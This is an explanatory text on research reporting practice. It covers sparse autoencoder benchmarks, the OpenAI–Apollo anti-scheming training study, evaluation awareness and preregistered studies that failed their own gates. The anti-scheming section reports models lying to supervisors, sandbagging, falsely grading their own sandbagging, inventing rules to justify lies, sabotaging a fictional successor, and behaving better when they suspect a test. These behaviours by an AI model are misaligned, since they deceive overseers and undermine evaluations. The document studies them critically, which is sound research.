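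The study also shows that improvement on a proxy metric may not carry over to a downstream task. Newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction error, but any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels also noted that few negative results on SAEs existed when they wrote the paper, although researchers had been scaling up the method for some time.

Authors who report that a method works should therefore show that they looked for the strongest simple alternative. They should give this baseline the same information as the new method, tune it with similar effort, and choose it without looking at the test scores. If a first result disappears against a better baseline, they should report both figures, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with 19.6% and 8.7%. Other researchers who see a gain over only a weaker baseline can then recognise its likely cause.

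Researchers who report a negative result should likewise test the losing method carefully, because a carelessly trained SAE would make any baseline look strong. This is why Google DeepMind's retraining matters, and why the next dispute was about how researchers had chosen the SAE features.

### AxBench and its partial rebuttal

Researchers can also use features to steer a model, as Anthropic did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They increase the feature's value while the model writes, hoping the related concept will appear in the answer. Anthropic's demonstration did not compare steering with asking the model to mention the bridge.

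*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. It tested how well different methods could detect and steer towards concepts, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language-model judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

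| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of additional training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference-in-means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. The linear probe was far better than the SAE at detection but worse at steering, so a negative result for SAEs on one task did not predict the result on the other.

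Wu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that SAEs "are not competitive" on either task. For detection, much of the problem was the feature labels, which a language model had written. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best matched their training examples, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the linear probe. A classifier that counted words did as well, so the higher score is not impressive, but it shows how strongly the result depended on the choice of feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality explains at least part of the poor performance. Choosing features this way did not help with steering.

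In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen reported much better steering with a different choice of features and labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active in posts with the tag and inactive in other posts. They removed rare tags, and features that had little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. To guard against overfitting, they developed the procedure on one layer and seven forums, leaving another layer and the other four forums for later checks.

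On several forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is true of weaker baselines such as difference-in-means but not of prompting, the simplest one. Jørgensen and Hansen state this shortfall plainly and call their work a partial rebuttal. They also report in an appendix that they did not manage to steer a Llama model well, a negative result that the abstract omits.

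Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it looks, because they used AxBench's published LoRA score instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting did better on these concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. They also selected the 50 best pairs, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a published list. AxBench therefore estimates how well SAEs steer towards a typical labelled concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen estimate how well SAEs steer when researchers may choose concepts that suit the method.

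Their choice of features did make a difference, though, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so that difference is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Autoencoders with random parts

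In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs that had been prevented from learning properly as a baseline. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. If these restricted SAEs scored as well as normal ones, a high score could not prove that an SAE had found real concepts.

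The abstract says the baselines "match" normal SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The detailed results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B show where the last two pairs come from.

| Version | Detecting concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 0.721 | 0.720 |
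| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Neither version came that close to normal SAEs on both tasks, so the abstract combines the best scores of different systems, much as LeCun said Meta had done with Llama 4. Across all the models and versions tested, normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper also uses the word "match" without defining how large a difference would still count as parity.

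The underlying finding is still important. Guessing would score 0.50 on detection, so an SAE with random directions achieved most of a normal SAE's improvement over guessing. Other work supports it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores on trained models and on models with random weights, which have learned no concepts. Chanin examined a standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

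These results are mostly about the tests. If a metric gives similar scores to good and bad SAEs, any score on it, high or low, is weak evidence about the method. Korznikov and colleagues say in the body of their paper that it is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Yet they end the preprint abstract with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the conference abstract, they conclude only that existing metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which fits the evidence better.

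The two abstracts also differ on an experiment with artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. The preprint's abstract says that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The conference abstract says that three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9%, so readers can tell that the fourth was an exception. The fourth design did much better on the artificial data, but not on real models.

### How far the negative results extend

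Each of these studies tested a particular use of SAEs against a particular alternative.

| Study | Task | Implementation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar requests | Probes on up to 50 features, before and after retraining on chat data | Linear probe |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks under difficult conditions | Probes on 16 or 128 features | Best of five ordinary methods |
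| Wu and colleagues | Detecting and steering towards 500 concepts per layer | Single features, mostly chosen by automatic labels | Prompting, additional training and simple directions |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Standard tests of SAE quality | Several SAE designs | SAEs with partly random components |

Because the papers specify these choices, other researchers could change one and see whether the result held. Jørgensen and Hansen changed the features and labels, and steering improved. The result for the prompting baseline did not change. If Wu and colleagues had reported only that SAEs cannot steer models, the later paper would have seemed to flatly contradict theirs, and readers would have had trouble working out why.

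*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares studies in which SAE classifiers did well with the negative findings of Kantamneni and colleagues. It concludes that the results need not contradict each other, because the studies used different features, baselines and ways of combining information across tokens. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary these choices one at a time while holding the model, layer, data and tuning effort constant.

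Several failures on different tasks are better evidence than one, and together they make it unlikely that SAEs are the general solution many researchers hoped for. But the failures are not fully independent. The first three studies in the table all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models, so a defect in that collection could affect all three. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main tests on a Llama model. Their study and the Google DeepMind post also share two contributors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

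Some readers drew broader conclusions than the evidence allowed. Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, complains in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that the field embraced SAEs without good evidence, paid little attention to early negative evaluations, and then abruptly lost interest when prominent supporters changed their minds. He compares the reaction to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves. Potts favours a rival family of methods, so he is not neutral, but his criticism applies to both supporters and sceptics.

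Research on narrower uses of SAEs continues. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (November 2026), for example, uses them to monitor the topics of a model's conversations. Smith and colleagues' result does not rule out success there, because the task is different, but it does show that researchers need to include a linear probe as a baseline. A linear probe takes little compute to train, and it nearly saturated a test that the DeepMind team had expected to favour SAEs.

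## Anti-scheming training: a safety gain with a competing explanation

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had reduced deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models about 30-fold. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so some of the improvement might not carry over.

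### Covert actions and the rules against them

Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers worry mostly about future systems with coherent long-term goals. Current models don't have such goals, as Apollo's chief executive explained in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). The team therefore measured a simpler behaviour, covert action, which *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Examples include lying to a supervisor and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

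The two models, o3 and o4-mini, were already in public use, and both write out their reasoning before they act. The team used a technique called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written set of rules. The first rule was "No covert actions or strategic deception, directly or indirectly." Others told the model to share its reasoning with people, and to refuse a task and raise the problem openly if it could not comply with the rules. The training had four steps:

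1. Give the model a task together with the rules, and record its reasoning and actions.
2. Keep only the runs in which it avoided covert actions and its reasoning referred to the rules.
3. Train the model on those runs with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes, on similar tasks. Reward only the actions and ignore the reasoning.

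The team ignored the reasoning in the last step because rewarding good reasoning might teach the model to write whatever pleases the grader.

The training tasks were narrow. In each one, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse. A model could pass by refusing everything, so the team added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

The tests were much broader. Different researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, from software engineering to company offices and strategic games. In one of them, o3 had to grade a record of its own sandbagging, and in rare cases it knowingly gave a false verdict.

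### What changed after training

The main results come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Explicit reasoning about being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Both counts deliberately include a covert action only if the model plainly stated its intent in its reasoning. The equivalent of six full-time staff spent several days reading the reasoning in every run that the scoring had flagged. This strict rule keeps honest mistakes out of the figures. But training that changes what a model writes in its reasoning could lower the count by more than it reduces covert actions. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double every rate. If that holds both before and after training,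 the strict rule did not create the improvement.

Some of the remaining covert actions were serious. Sometimes the model never mentioned the rules, and sometimes it cited them and lied anyway. In very rare cases, it invented a rule that allowed the lie.

To check whether the improvement would last, the team gave the trained o4-mini further training, mostly in coding, with more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, while the share of runs in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In another experiment, the team first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a fictional successor. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed this goal, but testers who looked hard enough could still find sabotage.

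The weakest result came from conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warned that these figures are not directly comparable with those for covert actions because it measured them differently. It did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but said awareness of being tested may be one factor. Another possibility is that false claims of success are a different problem from the secret rule-breaking in the training tasks.

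### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

This training could teach a model not to deceive, or it could teach the model to recognize tests of deception and be honest during them. Either would produce low rates of deception on the 26 evaluations, but only the first would help users.

The team edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of a test affects behaviour. When they removed remarks in which o3 had written that this might be a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. These edits provide better evidence than a correlation, because runs in which a model mentions a test may differ from other runs in many ways.

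The experiments show that awareness matters, but not how much of the thirtyfold reduction it explains. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of runs. Stated awareness can therefore account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate of covert actions fell, even if every one of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. The true share is probably much lower, because most runs had no covert action even before training.

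Awareness that the model does not write down is harder to rule out. Suppose the trained o3 silently recognised every test, and this reduced covert actions by the same proportion as the larger of the two effects in the experiments, from 24% to 13%. Its rate would then fall from 13% to about 7%, not to the measured 0.4%. However, the experiments may understate the effect, because removing a remark from the written reasoning could leave the model's suspicion in place. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave this as one possible reason the edits did not change behaviour more. A more direct check would be to remove awareness from the trained model and see whether its rate stayed near 0.4%.

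The evidence therefore suggests that the training changed the models' behavior in the tests, and that stated awareness explains less than half of the change. It is still uncertain how much of the change carries over to ordinary use, but the smaller improvement on realistic conversations is a better guide than the factor of 30.

The team had tried to avoid making the models more suspicious. According to Hobbhahn's later talk, it removed training examples that mentioned a test, but the models' awareness of being tested rose anyway. Awareness also rose, from 2.0% to 20.6%, in a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at capability. A newer model may therefore do better on a deception test even without safety training.

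### What each account kept

OpenAI and Apollo announced the work on the same day but included different details, and press coverage then left some of these out. The technology news site The Decoder covered the work in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, and Futurism covered it in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* (Tangermann).

| Finding | OpenAI | Apollo Research | The Decoder | Tangermann |
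|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in covert actions | Exact rates | Exact rates | Exact rates | "Roughly 30-fold" |
| Serious failures remained | Yes | Yes, with types | Yes, with types | Yes, with types |
| Smaller gain on realistic conversations | Exact rates | No | No | No |
| Awareness rose after training | Yes, no figures | Exact rates | Yes, no figures | No |
| Changing awareness changed behaviour | Direction only | Direction only | Direction only | No |
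| Hidden goal partly survived | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later training weakened the effect | No | Exact rates | Yes, no figures | No |

Both companies put the remaining failures and the problem of awareness near the top of their announcements, which is good practice. But each announcement omits the numbers for one of the two most important qualifications. OpenAI's leaves out the awareness rates, and Apollo's leaves out the result on realistic conversations.

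Apollo wrote that awareness could "partially" explain the lower rates, and Hobbhahn said it very likely could not explain everything, which fits the arithmetic above. He still called the thirtyfold improvement on unfamiliar tasks only a small step. He thought the usual standards of machine learning, by which it would be extraordinary, were too lenient for scheming because a future model might actively work against its training. Apollo therefore concluded that the method, as studied, would not be sufficient for future models.

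The press accounts were less careful. The Decoder suggested that the improvement might be due "less to genuine safety alignment" than to test-taking behaviour, a stronger claim than either company made. Tangermann went much further and wrote that the team had found it was teaching the AI to deceive people more effectively. OpenAI had described that outcome as a danger of training against scheming and designed its method to avoid it. The study could not rule this out, but it did not find that it had happened.

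By contrast, the headline of Crouse (2025), *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, led with the gain and replaced the names of two models with "AI". Researchers often generalise in the same way. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited abstracts of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, and estimated that 52.5% state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about the models tested.

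### Later work on evaluation awareness

Models soon began to mention being tested much more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly after the study, did so in 54% of Apollo's runs on the strictest measure, according to Hobbhahn, who said he could no longer trust the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic still judged the model safe but called the behaviour an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

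What models write about being tested is also an incomplete measure of their awareness. Heidari and colleagues applied a linear probe to six open-weight models, having trained it to distinguish prompts that mention a real user from prompts that mention an evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19. So few answers mentioned a test that a high correlation would have been hard to detect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and also found that they were barely correlated.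 Researchers who report low awareness therefore need to say which kind they measured.

Other work has exposed limits in experiments that edit a model's reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding style more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning. One model still used the style 7.0 percentage points more often in those contexts, and another 65.3 points more often. This shows that the behaviour can persist after the mentions of testing are removed. It does not show how common such a difference is in ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately trained it into these ones.

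Edits inside the model can have the opposite problem and overstate the effect of evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that suppressing neurons involved in stated evaluation awareness also made models refuse less. But some of those neurons contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, refusals partly recovered while stated awareness stayed low. Without this control, the experiment would have attributed too much of the drop in refusals to awareness.

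Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it treats the request as having no real consequences. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

In July 2026 researchers from Apollo and OpenAI published a method that does not depend on a model mentioning a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether a model behaves well because it expects a grader, the system that scores its answers, to reward good behaviour. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards honesty while OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed at any cost, and the other learned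 the reverse. The difference in behaviour is the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of honesty when the grader rewards honesty) − (rate of honesty when the grader rewards completion)

For example, if the first copy were honest in 80% of runs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that is honest for its own reasons, or because its developer wants honesty, would not show a large positive gap.

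The team applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. On two tests of honesty, the gap was small early in the run and large near the end. As a check, the team also tested models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their grading. On a coding-style test, one such model had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version, though the gap changed far less for a second model. These results do not show how the anti-scheming versions of o3 and o4-mini would respond. Applying the method to them would test the competing explanation fairly directly, because if a model behaved well under both sets of beliefs, its good conduct could not be an attempt to please the grader.

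### When safety scores rise with capability

Awareness is one competing explanation for a better safety score, and general capability is another. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow capability. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks in a table B, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
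2. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Model i's capability score is (B × PC₁)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its results.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. A single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation between the models.

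| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
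| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, so greater capability did not make models safer in every respect.

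The boundaries are less precise than they look in the table. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low, but even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval around 0.40 would run from about 0 to 0.7. Many of the models come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The strongest correlations are much safer to interpret, since the lower end of the interval for 0.82 is still above 0.6.

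A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure safety. If better models give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property may improve with capability, and conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems that greater capability will not solve. Their correlations are therefore better evidence about who deserves credit for an improvement than about whether it happened.

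The anti-scheming study compared each model with its own earlier version, so a general difference in capability is a less likely explanation for its results than it would be in a comparison of two generations of models. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how capability can affect comparisons between different models. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. If one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better) because the score also depends on accuracy. It can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

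Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions will hold once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a check on the ambiguous questions that measure bias. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind presented them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design, and they ask creators of new benchmarks to report their scores' correlation with capability.

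### Printing the rival explanation beside the gain

A paper should state a serious competing explanation in the same place as the improvement, together with whatever measurement bears on it. If the improvement is in the abstract, the explanation belongs there as well. Authors can't list every conceivable alternative, and a long list would hide the important ones. An explanation deserves this prominence if it predicts the same improvement and there is evidence that it operates in the systems under test. Evaluation awareness met both conditions in the anti-scheming study. A summary of that study could read:

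> Anti-scheming training reduced covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Explicit reasoning about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Removing such reasoning from o3's runs raised covert actions from 13% to 24%, so awareness of being tested may explain part of the reduction. In conversations resembling real use, which we scored differently, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%.

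The right measurement depends on the competing explanation. If the explanation is capability, researchers can report the benchmark's correlation with a capability score, or test the same model before and after the safety training and show whether its general abilities changed. If it is awareness, they can report how often the model mentions a test and how easily models recognise the benchmark as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool for measuring how easily models recognise a benchmark. Researchers can also rewrite some test items to look like ordinary use and compare the model's behaviour on the two versions.

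If the team has no measurement, it should say so and claim only what it observed. It can report that "covert actions fell in our tests", but saying "the model is less deceptive" requires an assumption about why the model behaved better.

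## Preregistered studies that failed their own gates

Researchers can usually find a favourable reading of a mixed result if they have not said beforehand what would count as success. Preregistration limits this by fixing the hypotheses, measures, thresholds and analysis in a dated record before the data exist, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. In 2026 several teams published preregistered AI studies that had failed at least one of their own gates, which are thresholds for continuing the study or making a claim.

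### A study that stopped before it began

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a language model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. One model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the observer, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was right. Because the study depended on these estimates, the team first required them to be stable. Three successive designs failed this requirement, and the planned study never began.

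For the second design, the team repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and set five requirements. The observer met four of them. For example, its probability estimates typically changed by only 0.0067 between the two measurements, well within the limit of 0.03. The fifth requirement was about order. The team ranked each group of four solutions by estimated probability, then compared the first ranking with the second using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

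ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of solutions and d is how many places each one moved. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. With four solutions, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The gate required a median of at least 0.90, so more than half of the groups had to keep exactly the same order. The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups were below 0.90.

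In the third design, the observer acted as a judge and ranked ten solutions in a single reply. The team sent 100 requests to a model and sent the same 100 to it again at least 24 hours later. The gate required 99% of the second replies to give the same full ranking as the first, but only 78% did.

The software worked in both tests. Every request got a reply in the right format, and the recorded model name never changed. Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 attempted requests before their follow-up experiments, but they warn in the abstract that this is not the sample size. The two verdicts are based on 31 groups and 100 repeated requests.

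### Why the readings were unstable

The first design asked the observer to answer A or B, where one letter meant "correct", but the observer was biased towards particular letters. When the team swapped the letters' meanings, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. The bias affected the observer's estimates about as strongly as the quality of the solutions did. In the second design, the team asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancelled most of the bias.

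Second, the solutions were too similar to rank. Only 16% of the problems had a mixture of right and wrong solutions. In a typical group, the two closest solutions had estimated probabilities 0.0000000003 apart, while the estimates moved by about 0.0067 from one measurement to the next. The order of such solutions is essentially random, so the rankings were unstable even though the probabilities were stable. More data would not have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version with 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls in all, and it failed the gate in all 500 simulated runs.

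The third problem was that the judge gave inconsistent replies to identical requests. The team had set its temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, so the replies should in principle have been identical. When the team repeated the 100 requests in ten sessions over two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days. Models from other companies had the same problem.

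| Model | Median agreement between sessions on the same day |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 77.5% |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% |

A likely reason is that companies process many customers' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects how the computer rounds its arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can reverse a near-tie. The team also ran an openly available judge on a private server, with software designed to prevent this effect. Among correctly formatted replies, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. Heavy load can therefore cause instability of this size, but the experiment does not prove that it did so at the four companies.

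The judge's rankings kept changing even though DeepSeek's server returned the same version code throughout, so recording the model's version does not solve the problem. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should therefore measure and report how often it gives the same judgment on the same input. Random variation matters more for a claim that depends on exact rankings than for an average over hundreds of items, where much of it cancels out.

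### One set of replies, three metrics

Zhu and Zhang also scored the failed next-day test in two other ways.

| Metric | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same full ranking of ten solutions | 78 of 100 |
| Same solution in first place | 95 of 100 |
| Same order within each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 (98.6%) |

The figures differ so much because a ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, the full ranking no longer matches, but 44 of the 45 pairs still do. Half of the 22 mismatches were single swaps of this kind. If every pair kept its order independently with probability q, the full ranking would match with probability q⁴⁵, so q would have to be 99.98% for the judge to pass the gate. The pairs are not independent, and Zhu and Zhang offer this formula only as an illustration.

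Neither of the other figures reaches 99%, although 98.6% rounds to it. The team had set the 99% threshold for full rankings, so anyone who changed the metric after seeing the result would also need a new threshold, and could choose one that looks reasonable, such as 95%. The judge would then pass under either alternative metric, and the paper could call it stable without misreporting any numbers.

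Pairwise agreement would have been a better metric than agreement on full rankings if the planned study had needed only the order within pairs, because full-ranking agreement would then have been stricter than the claim required. But the team would have had to choose it beforehand. Afterwards, researchers can find a plausible argument for any of the three metrics, so readers cannot tell whether the argument or the result came first. Keeping all three options open also gives a team three chances to pass. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out such a change in advance, and they report the two higher figures only to describe the failure.

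### Thresholds that nothing could meet

Zhu and Zhang are just as critical of their own gates. They had chosen thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99 without first measuring how stable instruments of the kind they were testing are, and they conclude that no such instrument could have met either one. They write that "a gate frozen on an unmeasured quantity tests nothing at full ceremony." A pilot of about 1,000 calls, roughly 2% of the original study's total, would have revealed the problem with both gates. Their later two-day test was that size and cost about 3 yuan. Even fewer calls would have revealed the problem with the 99% gate, since sending the 100 requests twice in one afternoon would probably have shown agreement of around 80%.

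They recommend calibrating a gate in three steps:

1. **Pilot.** Repeat identical measurements to find out how noisy the instrument is, and check how far apart the things it has to distinguish are.
2. **Simulate.** Use the pilot data to estimate how often the gate would pass an adequate instrument and how often it would pass an inadequate one. The first figure should be at least 90% and the second at most 10%.
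3. **Freeze.** Fix the gate only if it meets both targets, then collect new data.

For a simple gate, a formula can replace the simulation. If a judge repeats each ranking with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least c of n rankings match is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = c to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Suppose a study needs a judge that repeats 98% of its rankings, and one that repeats only 90% would be inadequate.

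| Gate | Chance that the 98% judge passes | Chance that the 90% judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99 of 100 | 40% | 0.03% |
| At least 95 of 100 | 98% | 6% |

The stricter gate would reject the adequate judge more often than not, while the other gate meets both targets.

A judge that reproduces only 80% of its rankings when asked again would fail either gate, but the team could make it more consistent by combining several replies. Zhu and Zhang simulated this from their own data, asking for each ranking several times and averaging the positions. Two such combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three replies each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The team would have to fix the number of replies beforehand and keep them all, because if it kept asking until two rankings matched, it would always pass eventually.

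Researchers could also use calibration as an excuse to lower a threshold until their instrument passes. To prevent this, they should base the threshold on what the study needs, much as they should with an equivalence margin. If the pilot shows that the instrument can't meet the threshold, they should improve the instrument or drop the study rather than lower the threshold.

### Was it the method, the instrument or the gate?

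A missed threshold has several possible explanations, and researchers can easily pick the wrong one, as Xun (2026) did at first in *Located but Not Releasable*. Xun studied a very small language model trained on questions about cause and effect. The model's activations contained information about the true causes, but its answers followed misleading correlations. Xun tried to fix this by adjusting the activations whenever a detector indicated that the model needed correction. The gate required a measure of how strongly the misleading correlations influenced the answers to be at most 0.08, but the result was 0.382.

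In the first log entry, Xun attributed this to the adjustment, which seemed to disturb the model without helping it. But the detailed records showed that the detector had not triggered once in the 2,400 answers where the model needed help, so the adjustment had never taken place. The experiment was a fair test of the whole system, which failed, but not of the adjustment.

Xun then preregistered a second experiment that dropped the detector and applied the adjustment to every answer. The pull fell to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, but both were still more than three times the limit, so this time the method itself had failed.

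A few checks can separate these explanations.

| What failed | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument | It gives different readings of the same thing, or wrong readings where the answer is known | Zhu and Zhang's judge repeated 78% of its rankings |
| The gate | The best available system would fail it, or a clearly inadequate one would pass | The 99% requirement for that judge |
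| The set-up | Records show that the method did not run as intended | Xun's detector never triggered |
| The method | The instrument, gate and set-up all pass these checks, but the result still falls short | Xun's adjustment, once it ran every time |

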